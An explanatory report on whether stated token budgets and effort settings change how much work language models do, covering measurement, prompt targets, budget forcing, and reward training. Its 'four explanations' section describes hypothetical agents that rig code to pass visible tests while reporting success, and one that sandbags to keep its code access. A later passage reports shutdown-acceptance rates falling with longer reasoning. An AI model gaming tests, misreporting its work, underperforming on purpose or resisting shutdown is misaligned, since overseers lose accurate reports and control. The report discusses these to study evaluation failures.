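# Do stated effort budgets change how much work language models actually do?

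## What an effort budget is and how effort is measured

An effort budget is a limit or target for how much work a language model does on a task. It is usually measured in tokens, the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. A budget can also be a deadline, a number of steps, or a level such as "low" or "high". Companies set budgets because they pay for every token and their users dislike waiting. Researchers who test models set them so that each test ends.

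Suppose a developer asks a model three times to fix a short program that gets some invoice totals wrong. The first time, she sets no limit. The second time, she adds only the words "use about 1,000 tokens" to the request. The third time, she leaves those words out and sets her software to stop the model at 1,000 tokens, without telling the model.

In the second run, nothing stops the model at token 1,000. It may write 700 tokens or 4,000, and the added words can affect the run only by changing what the model writes. In the third run, the model works much as it did in the first until the software cuts it off, perhaps before it has finished fixing the bug. If both runs fail, the model may have skimped in the second, but it had no reason to economise in the third.

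The words in the second run are a stated budget, meaning a limit or target that the model is told about, whether or not anything enforces it. Han, Wang and colleagues were already testing such wordings in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024), with prompts like "Let's think step by step and use less than 50 tokens". The cut-off in the third run is an enforced cap, which works whether or not the model knows of it.

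Another option is an effort setting, a control that a developer has trained its model to respond to. OpenAI, the maker of the GPT models, offers levels that run from "none" or "minimal" up to "max", depending on the model. Anthropic's *Effort*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes its version as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The setting affects explanations and tool calls as well as reasoning. A level also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of tokens. Anthropic calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, so "medium" means a different amount of thinking on each.

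A single request can include all of these. A sample request in Anthropic's *Task budgets* sets effort to "high", gives the model an advisory budget of 64,000 tokens with a running countdown, and sets a hard limit of 128,000 tokens on the output. The model may exceed the advisory budget, for instance when interrupting an action would be more disruptive than finishing it, but it cannot exceed the hard limit.

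### Separating the words from the cut-off

If the developer had both told the model about the 1,000-token budget and enforced it, and the repair had then failed, she could not have known whether the announcement made the model hurry or the model worked normally and hit the cap. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) points out that deployed systems often combine announcement and enforcement in this way. Tables of cost and accuracy cannot separate the two effects afterwards, because a failure that used few tokens looks the same as one the cap caused. The paper's experiment on program repair therefore varies announcement and enforcement independently.

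| Condition | Sentence added to the prompt | Where the software stops the run |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | An undisclosed safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens |
| Information only | The budget | The same undisclosed ceiling |
| Silent cap | None | The cap |
| Silent cap with placebo | A neutral sentence of matched length | The cap |
| Announced cap | The budget | The cap |

The budget sentence begins "This task has a total budget of" and then gives the number of tokens. Comparing the baseline with the information-only condition isolates the effect of this sentence, and comparing the baseline with the silent cap isolates the effect of the cut-off. Because any extra sentence can change a model's behaviour, there is also a placebo, which tells the model only that its task is one of a batch of automated evaluations. Only a difference between the announced cap and the placebo can count as an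 effect of knowing the budget.

This grid does not cover differences in training. Models are trained to follow a particular effort setting, but they interpret an ordinary sentence about tokens using whatever they have learned about such requests in general, so a finding about one does not carry over to the other.

### Why a model has no meter

A language model produces text one token at a time, each based on the text before it. Many current models first write reasoning tokens to work through the problem, then give a final answer. OpenAI says they usually write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. It bills these tokens as output and reports how many were used, but does not show their text. They also count toward any output limit, so a model with a low limit can reach it while still reasoning, and the user is charged without getting an answer.

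An agent is a model that works in a loop. The model calls a tool, for example to run a program's tests. The surrounding software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses that result to choose its next step. The loop continues until the model ends it or the software stops it.

Nothing in this process gives the model a running total. The network registers the order of its tokens, so it has some indication of how long the text has grown, but *ChronoState* (2026) notes that position in a text does not measure elapsed time. Position also does not show how much of a budget has been used. If a cap exists only in the software, nothing in the text reflects it until the cap is reached.

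Clock time is harder still for a model to judge. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The prompt does not reveal which of these applies. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, write the relation as

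T_wall = T_tok × V

where T_wall is the elapsed time, T_tok the number of tokens and V the seconds per token. If V held steady and the model knew it, the length of its own output would serve as a rough clock. On Garikaparthi's figures, though, V ranges from 0.02 to 0.1, so 1,000 tokens could mean 20 seconds or 100. The text that comes in from outside is a worse guide. A user may spend ten minutes composing one line or paste in a long document in a second, and a slow test suite may return a single word.

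A model can reliably track a time or token budget only if its input includes information about how much has been used or remains. For time, this can be a timestamp or a clock that an agent can call as a tool. For tokens, it is usually a countdown, a running report of how many remain. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 automatically receive updates on how much room they have left in their context window, the total text a model can take into account. For other Claude models that support a countdown, a developer has to set a task budget to get one.

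### Measuring the work

Token counts are the most common measure of effort because software already records them. For agents, researchers also count turns, tool calls, and the checks the agent ran on its own work, and they measure elapsed time. The last few are closer to what people usually mean by effort. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* describes effort in that product partly as how many files the model reads, how much it verifies, and how far it continues with a task before returning to the user.

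The share of budget used needs a little notation, which Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, supply. If an agent spends c_t tokens on turn t, its spending after k turns is

C_k = c_1 + c_2 + … + c_k

If an agent has a total budget of B tokens and has spent C_k by turn k, it has used a share C_k / B and has B − C_k left, which is the amount a countdown shows. To plan well, the agent would also need to know R_k = C_T − C_k, the number of tokens it will still spend by the final turn T, but nobody knows this until the run ends. Lin and colleagues call a token budget internal, to distinguish it from external budgets such as money or warehouse space, which an agent uses up through its actions.

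For a stated target, the natural measure is adherence error, which is tokens used minus tokens requested, divided by tokens requested. A model that writes 1,500 tokens when asked for 1,000 has an error of +0.5. One that writes 400 has an error of −0.6, which is a miss if the 1,000 was a target but compliance if it was an upper limit.

These numbers depend on the counting rule. In a worked example in Anthropic's *Task budgets*, an agent run with three requests totals 19,000 tokens when each new piece of text is counted once. Nabi and colleagues count the whole conversation so far plus the new output for every call, so the same run would total about 35,800 tokens. Definitions of a turn also differ. In the program-repair experiment, a turn is one attempted fix, whereas Anthropic counts everything an agent does in response to a user's message as one turn.

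A model can use more tokens without doing more work, for example by restating the problem, checking the same sum five times or retrying an approach it has already ruled out. The count can also rise when the text stays the same. *Claude Opus 4.7*, a page of notes on that model, reports that the same text takes 1.3 to 1.45 times as many tokens as under Opus 4.6, because the newer model divides text up differently. Length is also only loosely linked to success. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls token count a poor proxy for the quality of reasoning and treats it mainly as a sign of how hard the puzzle was. Hard questions lead to both long answers and wrong ones, so a chart in which long answers are more often wrong does not by itself show that the extra tokens did harm.

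Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, propose measuring effort by the proportion of "deep-thinking" tokens in an answer. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and a researcher can read off a provisional guess at the next token after every layer. If the guess settles early, Chen and colleagues infer that the token was easy. If it keeps changing until roughly the last 15 percent of the layers (layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model), they count the token as deep-thinking. This measure requires access to the model's internal states, which outsiders do not have for the leading commercial models. It also leaves out what an agent does with its tools.

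Time has a similar weakness, since an agent told to work for an hour can finish in ten minutes and wait out the rest. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) therefore records the running time, whether the agent was still working near the end of the run, whether it deliberately sat idle, and how well it scored on the task.

Researchers have to measure the outcome separately from effort. For questions with known answers, they score accuracy. For programming, they usually score the code with hidden tests, which the model cannot see and so cannot tailor its code to. They also check whether the final report is honest by comparing the agent's closing message with the record of the run. For example, if the message mentions passing tests, they check whether the agent ran any. A failed repair is a much smaller problem for the user if the agent reports it truthfully than if the agent says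 it works.

### Four explanations for one low score

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent ten faulty programs, a few visible tests for each, and a stated budget of 20,000 tokens. The evaluator then scores the repairs with hidden tests. The agent repairs four of the programs, although it is able to repair nine.

The agent may have been satisficing, which means stopping at a result it judged good enough even though more work could have improved it. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word in the 1950s for people who take the first option that meets their standard because looking for the best one takes too much effort. In this case, the agent makes one plausible fix to each program, stops with half its budget unused, and truthfully reports that it has not examined unusual inputs. If the user wanted a quick job, the agent has done nothing wrong.

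The model may instead have cut corners, which means skipping or faking part of the required work while presenting the result as complete. In that case, it repairs four programs properly, makes the other six return the answers that the visible tests expect, and reports ten successful repairs. Rigging the code this way is also reward hacking, which means satisfying a test's literal requirements without achieving its purpose.

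The evaluator may be at fault. Perhaps the software enforced the 20,000-token budget and stopped the agent after the fourth program, or gave it no way to run code. This is under-elicitation, a result below what the model could do because the test did not bring out the ability. Under the standard in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), a test should either bring performance close to the ceiling of the system's capabilities or have a known way to extrapolate from the observed performance to that ceiling.

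The last explanation is sandbagging, in which an agent strategically underperforms on an evaluation. Among the files, the agent finds a note that any model repairing more than five programs will lose its access to the company's code, so it deliberately leaves six faults in place. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) contrasts this with genuine incompetence, where the agent scores low because it can't do better.

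These explanations can overlap. Under-elicitation is a property of the measurement, so an agent that satisfices because the evaluator mentioned a small budget has also been under-elicited. A low effort setting can also cause under-elicitation. Anthropic describes lower effort as leaving a model's core capabilities intact while reducing the time it spends planning, exploring options and verifying its work. The record of a run often shows whether the agent made a false report or hit a cap too early. Satisficing and sandbagging are harder to tell apart because both can produce a short run with unspent budget and six broken programs. Distinguishing them requires tests designed for that purpose.

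## Token targets written into the prompt of a reasoning model

The simplest way to ask a model for less work is to put a token target in the prompt. Han and colleagues tested this in December 2024, when most models wrote out their reasoning only if a user asked for it, typically with "Let's think step by step", and did so in the visible answer. They suspected that much of this text was padding, perhaps because the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer detailed ones.

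One example in the paper is a word problem about a week of after-work activities, including a one-hour yoga class and a cooking class nine times as long. The correct total is 17 hours. The researchers gave the problem to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with four different instructions.

| Instruction | Tokens written | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 15 | 12.5 hours (wrong) |
| Think step by step | 258 | 17 hours |
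| Think step by step, in less than 50 tokens | 86 | 17 hours |
| Think step by step, in less than 10 tokens | 157 | 17 hours |

The model exceeded both budgets. Its adherence error was (86 − 50) / 50 = +0.72 with the 50-token budget and (157 − 10) / 10 = +14.7 with the 10-token budget. Even so, asking for 50 tokens cut the working to a third of its original length, and the answer was still right. Asking for 10 shortened the working much less.

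Below a certain point, a smaller budget leads to more tokens, a pattern Han and colleagues call token elasticity. They also found it on college-level maths problems with both GPT-4o-mini and Yi-lightning. They attribute it to the model being unable to fit the working into so few tokens, so it does not follow the instruction and goes back to reasoning at length. In the yoga example, the 10-token request still produced 101 fewer tokens than no request at all, so the output returned only partway to its original length.

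To find the best budget for a problem, they started from the length of the unrestricted answer and kept halving the number in the prompt for as long as the answer stayed correct. This method assumes that if one budget is enough for a correct answer, any larger budget is too, which held for 90.91 percent of the problems they sampled from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. Because of token elasticity, the smallest budget that gives a correct answer may not produce the shortest output, so they also required each cut to reduce the number of tokens the model writes. In the yoga problem, a cut from 50 tokens to 10 would fail this condition, because the output grows from 86 tokens to 157.

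This search works only if someone already knows the correct answer. For ordinary use, Han and colleagues had the model first estimate how many tokens a question needed, then put that estimate into the prompt as the budget. On average, this cut token use by 67 percent and lowered accuracy by less than 3 percent, even though the budgets were poor predictions of actual length.

### Models trained to reason at length

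DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, writes out long reasoning before answering, without being asked to. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), Marjanovic, Patel and colleagues tested whether a prompt could control the length of that reasoning. They used problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, and set targets of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. In the prompt, they told the model to finish within 100 tokens of the target and added, "Take the budget very seriously and keep track of it."

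R1 reasoned for about 8,000 tokens whatever the target. Raising the target from 1,000 to 2,000 lengthened the average response by about 20 percent, and raising it from 2,000 to 32,000 added only another 5 percent. Two other wordings of the prompt gave the same pattern. In all these experiments, Marjanovic and colleagues found only one response that mentioned the budget.

If R1's output is rounded to 8,000 tokens at each target, its adherence error was about +7 at the 1,000-token target, 0 at 8,000 and −0.75 at 32,000. Someone who tested only the 8,000-token target would have concluded that R1 follows budgets almost perfectly. A test of adherence therefore needs several targets, some well below the model's usual length and some well above it.

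Accuracy on the AIME problems was also unrelated to the target. This is weak evidence about whether extra reasoning improves accuracy, because the amount of reasoning barely changed.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran a similar test on much easier problems from GSM8K. Verma asked Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B to keep their reasoning under a token target, and averaged the results over five repetitions.

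| Measure | Model | Target of 256 | Target of 512 | Target of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | Qwen3-8B | 433 | 667 | 735 |
| Tokens used | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 397 | 479 | 565 |
| Adherence error | Qwen3-8B | +69% | +30% | −28% |
| Adherence error | Qwen3-30B-A3B | +55% | −6% | −45% |
| Accuracy | Qwen3-8B | 92.0% | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| Accuracy | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97.3% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

At the tightest target, 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens, which is 69 percent over. At the loosest, 1,024 tokens, it used 735, which is 28 percent under. It exceeded the 256-token target on 82.5 percent of problems and the 1,024-token target on 15.7 percent.

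Verma concludes that both models moved toward a length that the problem determined, overshooting tight targets and undershooting loose ones. Overshooting is the more serious miss, because a model that uses 735 tokens when asked to stay under 1,024 has still complied. The budget failed as a way of saving tokens because the models overshot the tight targets, which would have saved the most.

The request also affected the Qwen models more than it had affected R1. When Verma asked for four times as many tokens, Qwen3-8B used 70 percent more, or about 30 percent more for each doubling of the target. Qwen3-30B-A3B used about 19 percent more per doubling, and R1 about 5 percent more. A model that followed its targets exactly would use 100 percent more per doubling.

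The first doubling of the target lengthened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 54 percent, but the second lengthened it by only 10 percent. The model may use around 700 or 800 tokens on these problems when nothing constrains it, in which case a target would shorten its reasoning somewhat but not lengthen it. That usual length is a guess, because Verma's comparison has no run without a target.

Accuracy stayed about the same for both models, and Verma attributes the differences to random variation between repetitions. Scores were already around 90 percent or higher, so longer reasoning could not have raised them much.

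### Raising a limit that models do not reach

Budgets set in software show a related pattern. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) tested models on ten sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects including medicine, physics and graduate-level science. Their test software allowed 1,024 reasoning tokens at its low setting and 8,192 at its medium setting, with a separate 4,096 tokens for the answer. The prompt did not mention the budget.

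At the medium setting, the four models' average use ranged from 590 reasoning tokens per question for GPT-5.4 to 1,611 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or 7 to 20 percent of the allowance. Raising the allowance eightfold, from low to medium, increased accuracy by 0.48 to 2.10 percentage points.

The arithmetic of a limit explains most of this. Suppose a model would reason for N tokens on a question if nothing stopped it, and the software stops it at B tokens. The number of tokens it uses is then

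tokens used = the smaller of N and B

Raising the limit B has no effect on questions where the number of tokens the model needs, N, was already below it. Suppose a model needs 300 tokens on each of nine questions and 5,000 on a tenth. It averages 372 tokens per question with a limit of 1,024, and 770 with a limit of either 8,192 or 24,576. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 could help only on the tenth question, and raising it again to 24,576 could not help on any.

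As the invented example also shows, a limit can affect some attempts even when average use is well below it. In the real test, average use rose by 342 to 788 tokens per question between the low and medium settings, so the smaller limit had probably cut off some of the longest attempts. The models may also have adjusted their reasoning to the setting, since a commercial model can receive it as an instruction about effort as well as a cut-off.

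Preet and colleagues found that turning reasoning on could matter far more than increasing its budget. Turning it on added 12.74 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 4 used 406 reasoning tokens per question and scored 68.11 percent, the same as with no reasoning. When asked not to reason, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 still did so on 18.2 percent of questions, using an average of 1,369 tokens each time.

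*Confucius Code Agent* (2025) also reports diminishing returns on programming tasks, where raising Claude Sonnet 4's thinking allowance above 16,000 tokens brought little further benefit. It adds that the allowance does not precisely control how long Claude reasons.

### Forcing the reasoning to end

A cap on output tokens can be a clumsy way to limit reasoning, because it may stop the model before it writes an answer. In a separate run, Verma tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with reasoning on and its whole output capped at 256 tokens. Every attempt used all 256 tokens on reasoning, and accuracy was 8.4 percent. When Verma only asked the same model to reason for 256 tokens, it exceeded that target and got 92.0 percent right.

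Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, introduced a gentler method called budget forcing. Reasoning models mark the point where reasoning ends and the answer begins. The software inserts that marker once the model has used its reasoning allowance, so the model answers from whatever it has worked out so far. The software can also lengthen the reasoning by adding the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop, which often leads the model to recheck its work. Lengthening the reasoning this way raised their own model's score on the AIME problems from 50 to 57 percent.

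In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) compared forced endings with budgets written into the prompt. They tested seven downloadable models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of coding problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens for reasoning and answer combined. Some models often used all 32,000 tokens on reasoning and never wrote any code. In 94 percent of these failures, the model was looping, repeating the same stretch of text at least three times.

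In one condition, the prompt told the model to use no more than 8,000 reasoning tokens. This made a substantial difference to only one model, OLMo3-7B, whose share of attempts over 8,000 tokens fell from 36 to 22 percent. Most of the others changed much less, and OpenReason-7B went over the limit more often with the instruction than without it.

Twist and colleagues forced models to stop reasoning by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker at a fixed point, testing cut-offs from 0 to 28,000 tokens. CodeReason-7B scored almost 20 percentage points higher at a moderate cut-off than when it reasoned freely. Llama-R1-8B wrote about 300,000 tokens per correct answer when reasoning freely, but about 61,000 at its best cut-off. Much of the improvement probably came from attempts that would otherwise have looped until they reached the output limit. Ending the reasoning early gives the model some chance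 of writing a working program in those cases, even if its reasoning is unfinished.

These gains are upper estimates, because Twist and colleagues picked each model's best cut-off after seeing the scores. The models also always chose the most likely next token, and looping may be more or less common under other settings.

No single cut-off suited every model and task. OpenReason-7B did best on average with no reasoning at all. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B often kept improving with later cut-offs on hard programming problems, but gained most of the benefit within the first few thousand tokens on questions about what a short piece of code does. *Mid-Think* (2026) describes the same difficulty with Qwen3-14B on maths problems. Fixed limits of 2,000 to 4,000 tokens shortened the output but lowered accuracy on harder problems, because the person setting the limit does not know in advance how much reasoning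 each problem needs. Prompting the model to reason less shortened its reasoning only partly.

Some instructions without a number had larger effects than the 8,000-token budget, and some of those effects were harmful. One prompt told models to skip step-by-step reasoning and briefly consider inputs, outputs, edge cases and design choices. It reduced the share of attempts in which Qwen3-8B never reached an answer from 21.4 to 3.6 percent, while accuracy stayed similar. But the same prompt and a plain request to be concise lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 17 to 19 percentage points, although that model had seldom run out of tokens without them. The 8,000-token budget largely preserved its accuracy.

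### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

So far, extra reasoning has mostly been either useful or wasteful. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which it makes answers worse. In one task, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, followed by up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and is then asked how many fruits there are, which is always two.

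The study varied the length of the reasoning by stating a budget. For Claude and the downloadable models, the prompt included a number of tokens, such as 1,024 or 4,096, a phrase such as "think harder", and the instruction "YOU MUST USE ALL OF YOUR THINKING TOKENS". For OpenAI's models, the study used the built-in low, medium and high levels. All nine models wrote more when the requested budget was larger, though not in proportion to it.

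As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer about the fruit, its accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and 90 percent. It fell to about 80 percent when irrelevant code snippets replaced the probabilities. The written reasoning shows models considering the simple answer and then returning to the distracting material, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3, however, stayed stable with the probability statements and rose with the code snippets.

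In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor. With longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions became less accurate. Adding 8 or 16 examples of other students with their real grades largely removed the problem.

Gema and colleagues designed or selected these tasks to expose such failures. The models stayed highly accurate with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests, so the results do not mean that longer reasoning is usually harmful.

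The researchers also ran the tasks without mentioning any budget. They collected five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy at each rank. Long answers were often less accurate here too, sometimes by much more. On the fruit questions with five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent for its shortest answers to 30 percent for its longest, but it showed no such drop when the prompt set the length.

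The ranking compares answers to the same question, so the long ones can't simply belong to harder questions. But a model's answer may be long because it made a mistake early on and the extra text is an attempt to correct it, in which case the error caused the length. Stated budgets avoid this problem because the experimenters choose them, so a model's early mistakes can't affect which budget it receives.

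The difference is clearest on logic-grid puzzles, where a solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. Among answers written without a budget, longer ones were less accurate for all nine models. When researchers requested more reasoning through the prompt or a setting, the three Claude models and o3-mini became more accurate and the other five showed no clear trend. Gema and colleagues suggest that an explicit budget may keep models from exploring aimlessly. Models may also simply write more when they are stuck, in which case the extra reasoning did not cause the errors. The fruit questions are better evidence of harm, because Claude Opus 4 lost accuracy on them under requested budgets too. Claude models also lost accuracy when told in the prompt that they did not need to use the whole budget.

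Gema and colleagues asked models whether they were willing to be switched off. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60 to 47 percent as its reasoning grew longer, while o3's rose from 72 to 76 percent. Results on most of the other safety questions were flat or irregular.

### Does the problem set the length?

The evidence that reasoning length depends more on the problem than on the requested length is strongest for DeepSeek-R1 on competition maths, where making the target 32 times as large lengthened the reasoning by only about a quarter. The evidence is weaker for the two Qwen3 models on school arithmetic, because their reasoning grew noticeably with the target. The coding experiment also supports this claim for most of its models, but it tested only one target. GPT-4o-mini is a counterexample because it cut its working by two-thirds when asked for 50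 tokens. None of these models is recent, and the newest, OLMo3-7B from the coding experiment, dates from December 2025.

Gema and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the finding on R1, which was one of the nine models that wrote more when asked for more. Differences between the tasks may explain much of this. A competition problem already takes R1 thousands of tokens, whereas counting two fruits takes almost none, so R1 has plenty of room to write more. The instruction to use every token was also stronger than an ordinary target. The smallest budget in that experiment was zero, which the researchers enforced for R1 by inserting an empty reasoning section.

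In the same experiment, Claude models reasoned for longer as the number of distracting statements rose, although the task was still to count two things. The length of their reasoning followed how complicated the prompt looked more closely than how hard the question was.

According to Marjanovic and colleagues, token targets have little effect on R1 because its training rewarded correct answers in the right format but not meeting a length target. When they trained a small Qwen model with an added reward for finishing within 100 tokens of the target, it learned to adjust the length of its reasoning to the number in the prompt.

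## Effort settings and countdowns that models are trained to follow

Without special training, models respond weakly and unevenly to a token target in the prompt. Developers can strengthen this effect with reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends on the budget, the model can learn to work within it.

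### Scoring answers on length as well as correctness

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Process*, tried a very simple score of this kind on Qwen3-8B, using about 12,000 difficult maths problems. They gave each problem a budget of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens at random, and paired each budget with a sentence about time. The sentence for 1,000 tokens was "Now time is urgent, please give me an answer immediately." The one for 8,000 offered the model a lot of time to think. If B is the budget and L the length of the solution in tokens, the reward was

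reward = 1 if the answer is correct and L ≤ B

reward = 0 otherwise

A correct answer that runs one token over the budget therefore earns the same as a wrong one.

The training method collects ten attempts at the same problem and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Suppose all ten attempts are correct but only four fit within 1,000 tokens. Those four earn 1 and the others earn 0, for an average of 0.4, so training makes the four short attempts more likely and the six long ones less likely. If the reward depended on correctness alone, all ten would earn 1, and training would not favor the short ones.

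For comparison, Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model on correctness alone, with the same 8,000-token output limit. They then tested both models on 1,000 new problems and let them write up to 32,768 tokens. Budgeted success is the share of problems that a model solved within the requested budget.

| Budget | Training reward | Budgeted success | Accuracy at any length | Average tokens |
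|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Correct and within budget | 0.733 | 0.765 | 472 |
| 1,000 | Correct | 0.284 | 0.786 | 1,892 |
| 2,000 | Correct and within budget | 0.691 | 0.691 | 522 |
| 2,000 | Correct | 0.557 | 0.772 | 1,755 |
| 4,000 | Correct and within budget | 0.755 | 0.763 | 1,028 |
| 4,000 | Correct | 0.696 | 0.794 | 2,444 |
| 8,000 | Correct and within budget | 0.783 | 0.783 | 1,124 |
| 8,000 | Correct | 0.795 | 0.811 | 2,413 |

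With a 1,000-token budget, the model trained only on correctness solved 78.6 percent of the problems, but about half of all its answers were correct but over budget. Training with the budget reward nearly eliminated such answers. It lowered raw accuracy by 2.1 percentage points at this budget, which is within the margin of error, and by 8.1 points at 2,000 tokens. The original Qwen3-8B averaged 7,554 tokens when given the 1,000-token budget and never solved a problem within it.

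Some of this improvement came from the model becoming briefer in general. A model that wrote 500 tokens whatever the prompt asked for would also do well on budgeted success, and the budget-trained model used only 1,124 tokens on average when it had 8,000. The reward gave it no reason to use more, since it penalised overspending and nothing else. But the model did also respond to the budget. It wrote 2.4 times as much at 8,000 tokens as at 1,000, while the model trained on correctness wrote only 1.3 times as much. (Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different averages for the budget-trained model, which would make the ratio 3.3.)

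The token limit enforced during training also affected response length. Li and colleagues trained a third copy on correctness with a limit of 16,000 tokens, and it averaged 5,120 tokens at the 1,000-token budget, compared with 1,892 for the copy limited to 8,000. An attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer receives no reward, so a lower limit favours shorter reasoning even if length isn't part of the reward.

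### Sharing one budget across many turns

An agent has a harder problem, because it must divide its budget among many actions before knowing what each will reveal. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to do this. Most of their tasks came from AppWorld, a simulation in which an agent writes code to carry out errands in music, payment and other apps. The budget limited tokens, calls to the apps, or steps (one step was one block of code). The agent saw the total in the prompt and the amount remaining after every turn.

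Untrained models often failed to complete tasks within budget, even with a countdown. With 36 steps, the highest step budget, the larger model successfully completed only 37 percent of tasks within budget and the smaller one 19 percent. When the budget was in tokens, the larger model stayed within it less than half the time. Training on task success alone helped somewhat, but the trained models used about the same amount whatever the budget was.

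Lamb and colleagues compared eleven training objectives, ten of which took the budget into account. Their Gate objective is the same rule Li and colleagues used. Gate-Neg gives −1 to any run that goes over budget, and Sigmoid-Gate subtracts a penalty that grows smoothly with the size of the overspend. Dual combines a penalty for the size of the overspend with one that rises if the model overspends too often at that budget. The table below gives the rewards for four possible runs.

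| Run | Gate | Gate-Neg | Sigmoid-Gate | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds within budget | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fails within budget | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Succeeds after spending 1.5 times the budget | 0 | −1 | 0.54 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Fails after spending 1.5 times the budget | 0 | −1 | −0.46 | −0.75 to −0.25 |

Under Gate-Neg, an agent that is unlikely to finish in time does better by giving up within budget than by continuing. Agents trained this way generally stayed within budget most often, but they solved fewer tasks. Their rate of success within budget was on average 6.0 percentage points below that of the best objective at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for Gate and 2.9 for Dual. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsh penalty makes agents hesitant as they approach the limit.

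Stopping each training run when its budget ran out did worse than Gate by an average of 7.6 points. The software keeps every such run within budget, so training never exposes the agent to the consequences of overspending.

Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual also made more app calls per step when they had fewer steps, about 1.9 with a budget of 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. Agents trained only on success made about one call per step at either budget. In BabyAI, a game in which the agent moves around a grid, one agent with a budget of 7 turns planned its route, sent seven moves in a single turn and finished in four turns. Most of the gains carried over to budgets the agents had not trained on, to harder AppWorld tasks, and to a separate set of personal-assistant tasks.

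No agent stayed within budget every time. The prompts explained how to save each resource, for example by putting several app calls into one step, and Lamb and colleagues did not test the training without that advice. Most comparisons also used a single training run. When the researchers repeated the training for two objectives, the scores for one varied by around ten points at middling budgets, so the small gaps between the leading objectives may not be meaningful.

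### Effort levels in products

Commercial models can get their effort levels from similar training. Lamb and colleagues attribute the Gate-Neg rule to the developers of the Kimi K3 model. For agent tasks, those developers trained a separate expert model for each effort level, using a reward that drops sharply at a limit, and then trained a single model to imitate them all.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), developers set the reasoning level of these models, which anyone can download, by including a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system message, the text that sets up a conversation before the user's first request. The phrase contains no number and nothing enforces it. It works because OpenAI trained the models to support low, medium and high levels, with longer reasoning on average at each higher level.

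Raising the effort setting from low to high increased the larger model's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 56.3 to 95.8 percent, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, from 47.9 to 62.4 percent. The model scored about 90 percent at every effort level on HealthBench Consensus, a test of health conversations.

*BiasTrace* (2026) found that the larger gpt-oss model averaged 86 reasoning tokens at medium effort and 24 at low effort on questions that test for social bias, and that it often wrote no reasoning at low effort. OpenAI reports that the smaller model averages more than 20,000 reasoning tokens on AIME problems. So the effort level changes the length of the reasoning, but the problem affects it much more.

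Anthropic trains its models on how to behave at each effort level, which they receive as part of the request. The current models have five levels, from "low" to "max", and most default to "high". Anthropic says that at lower levels, Claude tends to combine several operations into fewer tool calls and to start work without first explaining its plan. It also says that in Claude Code, its programming agent, a low setting makes the model more likely to ask the user for missing context than to use tokens finding it.

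In long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, at low effort. Anthropic therefore advises Claude Code users to raise the effort level if the model made a mistake because it missed a file or did not run the tests. If the model had the relevant information and clearly tried but still failed, Anthropic recommends a more capable model.

### What higher levels buy

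Published results for 2026 models mostly show scores rising with effort, though by very different amounts. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests agents on large data-analysis tasks of the kind that companies have. Its results include these average scores:

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
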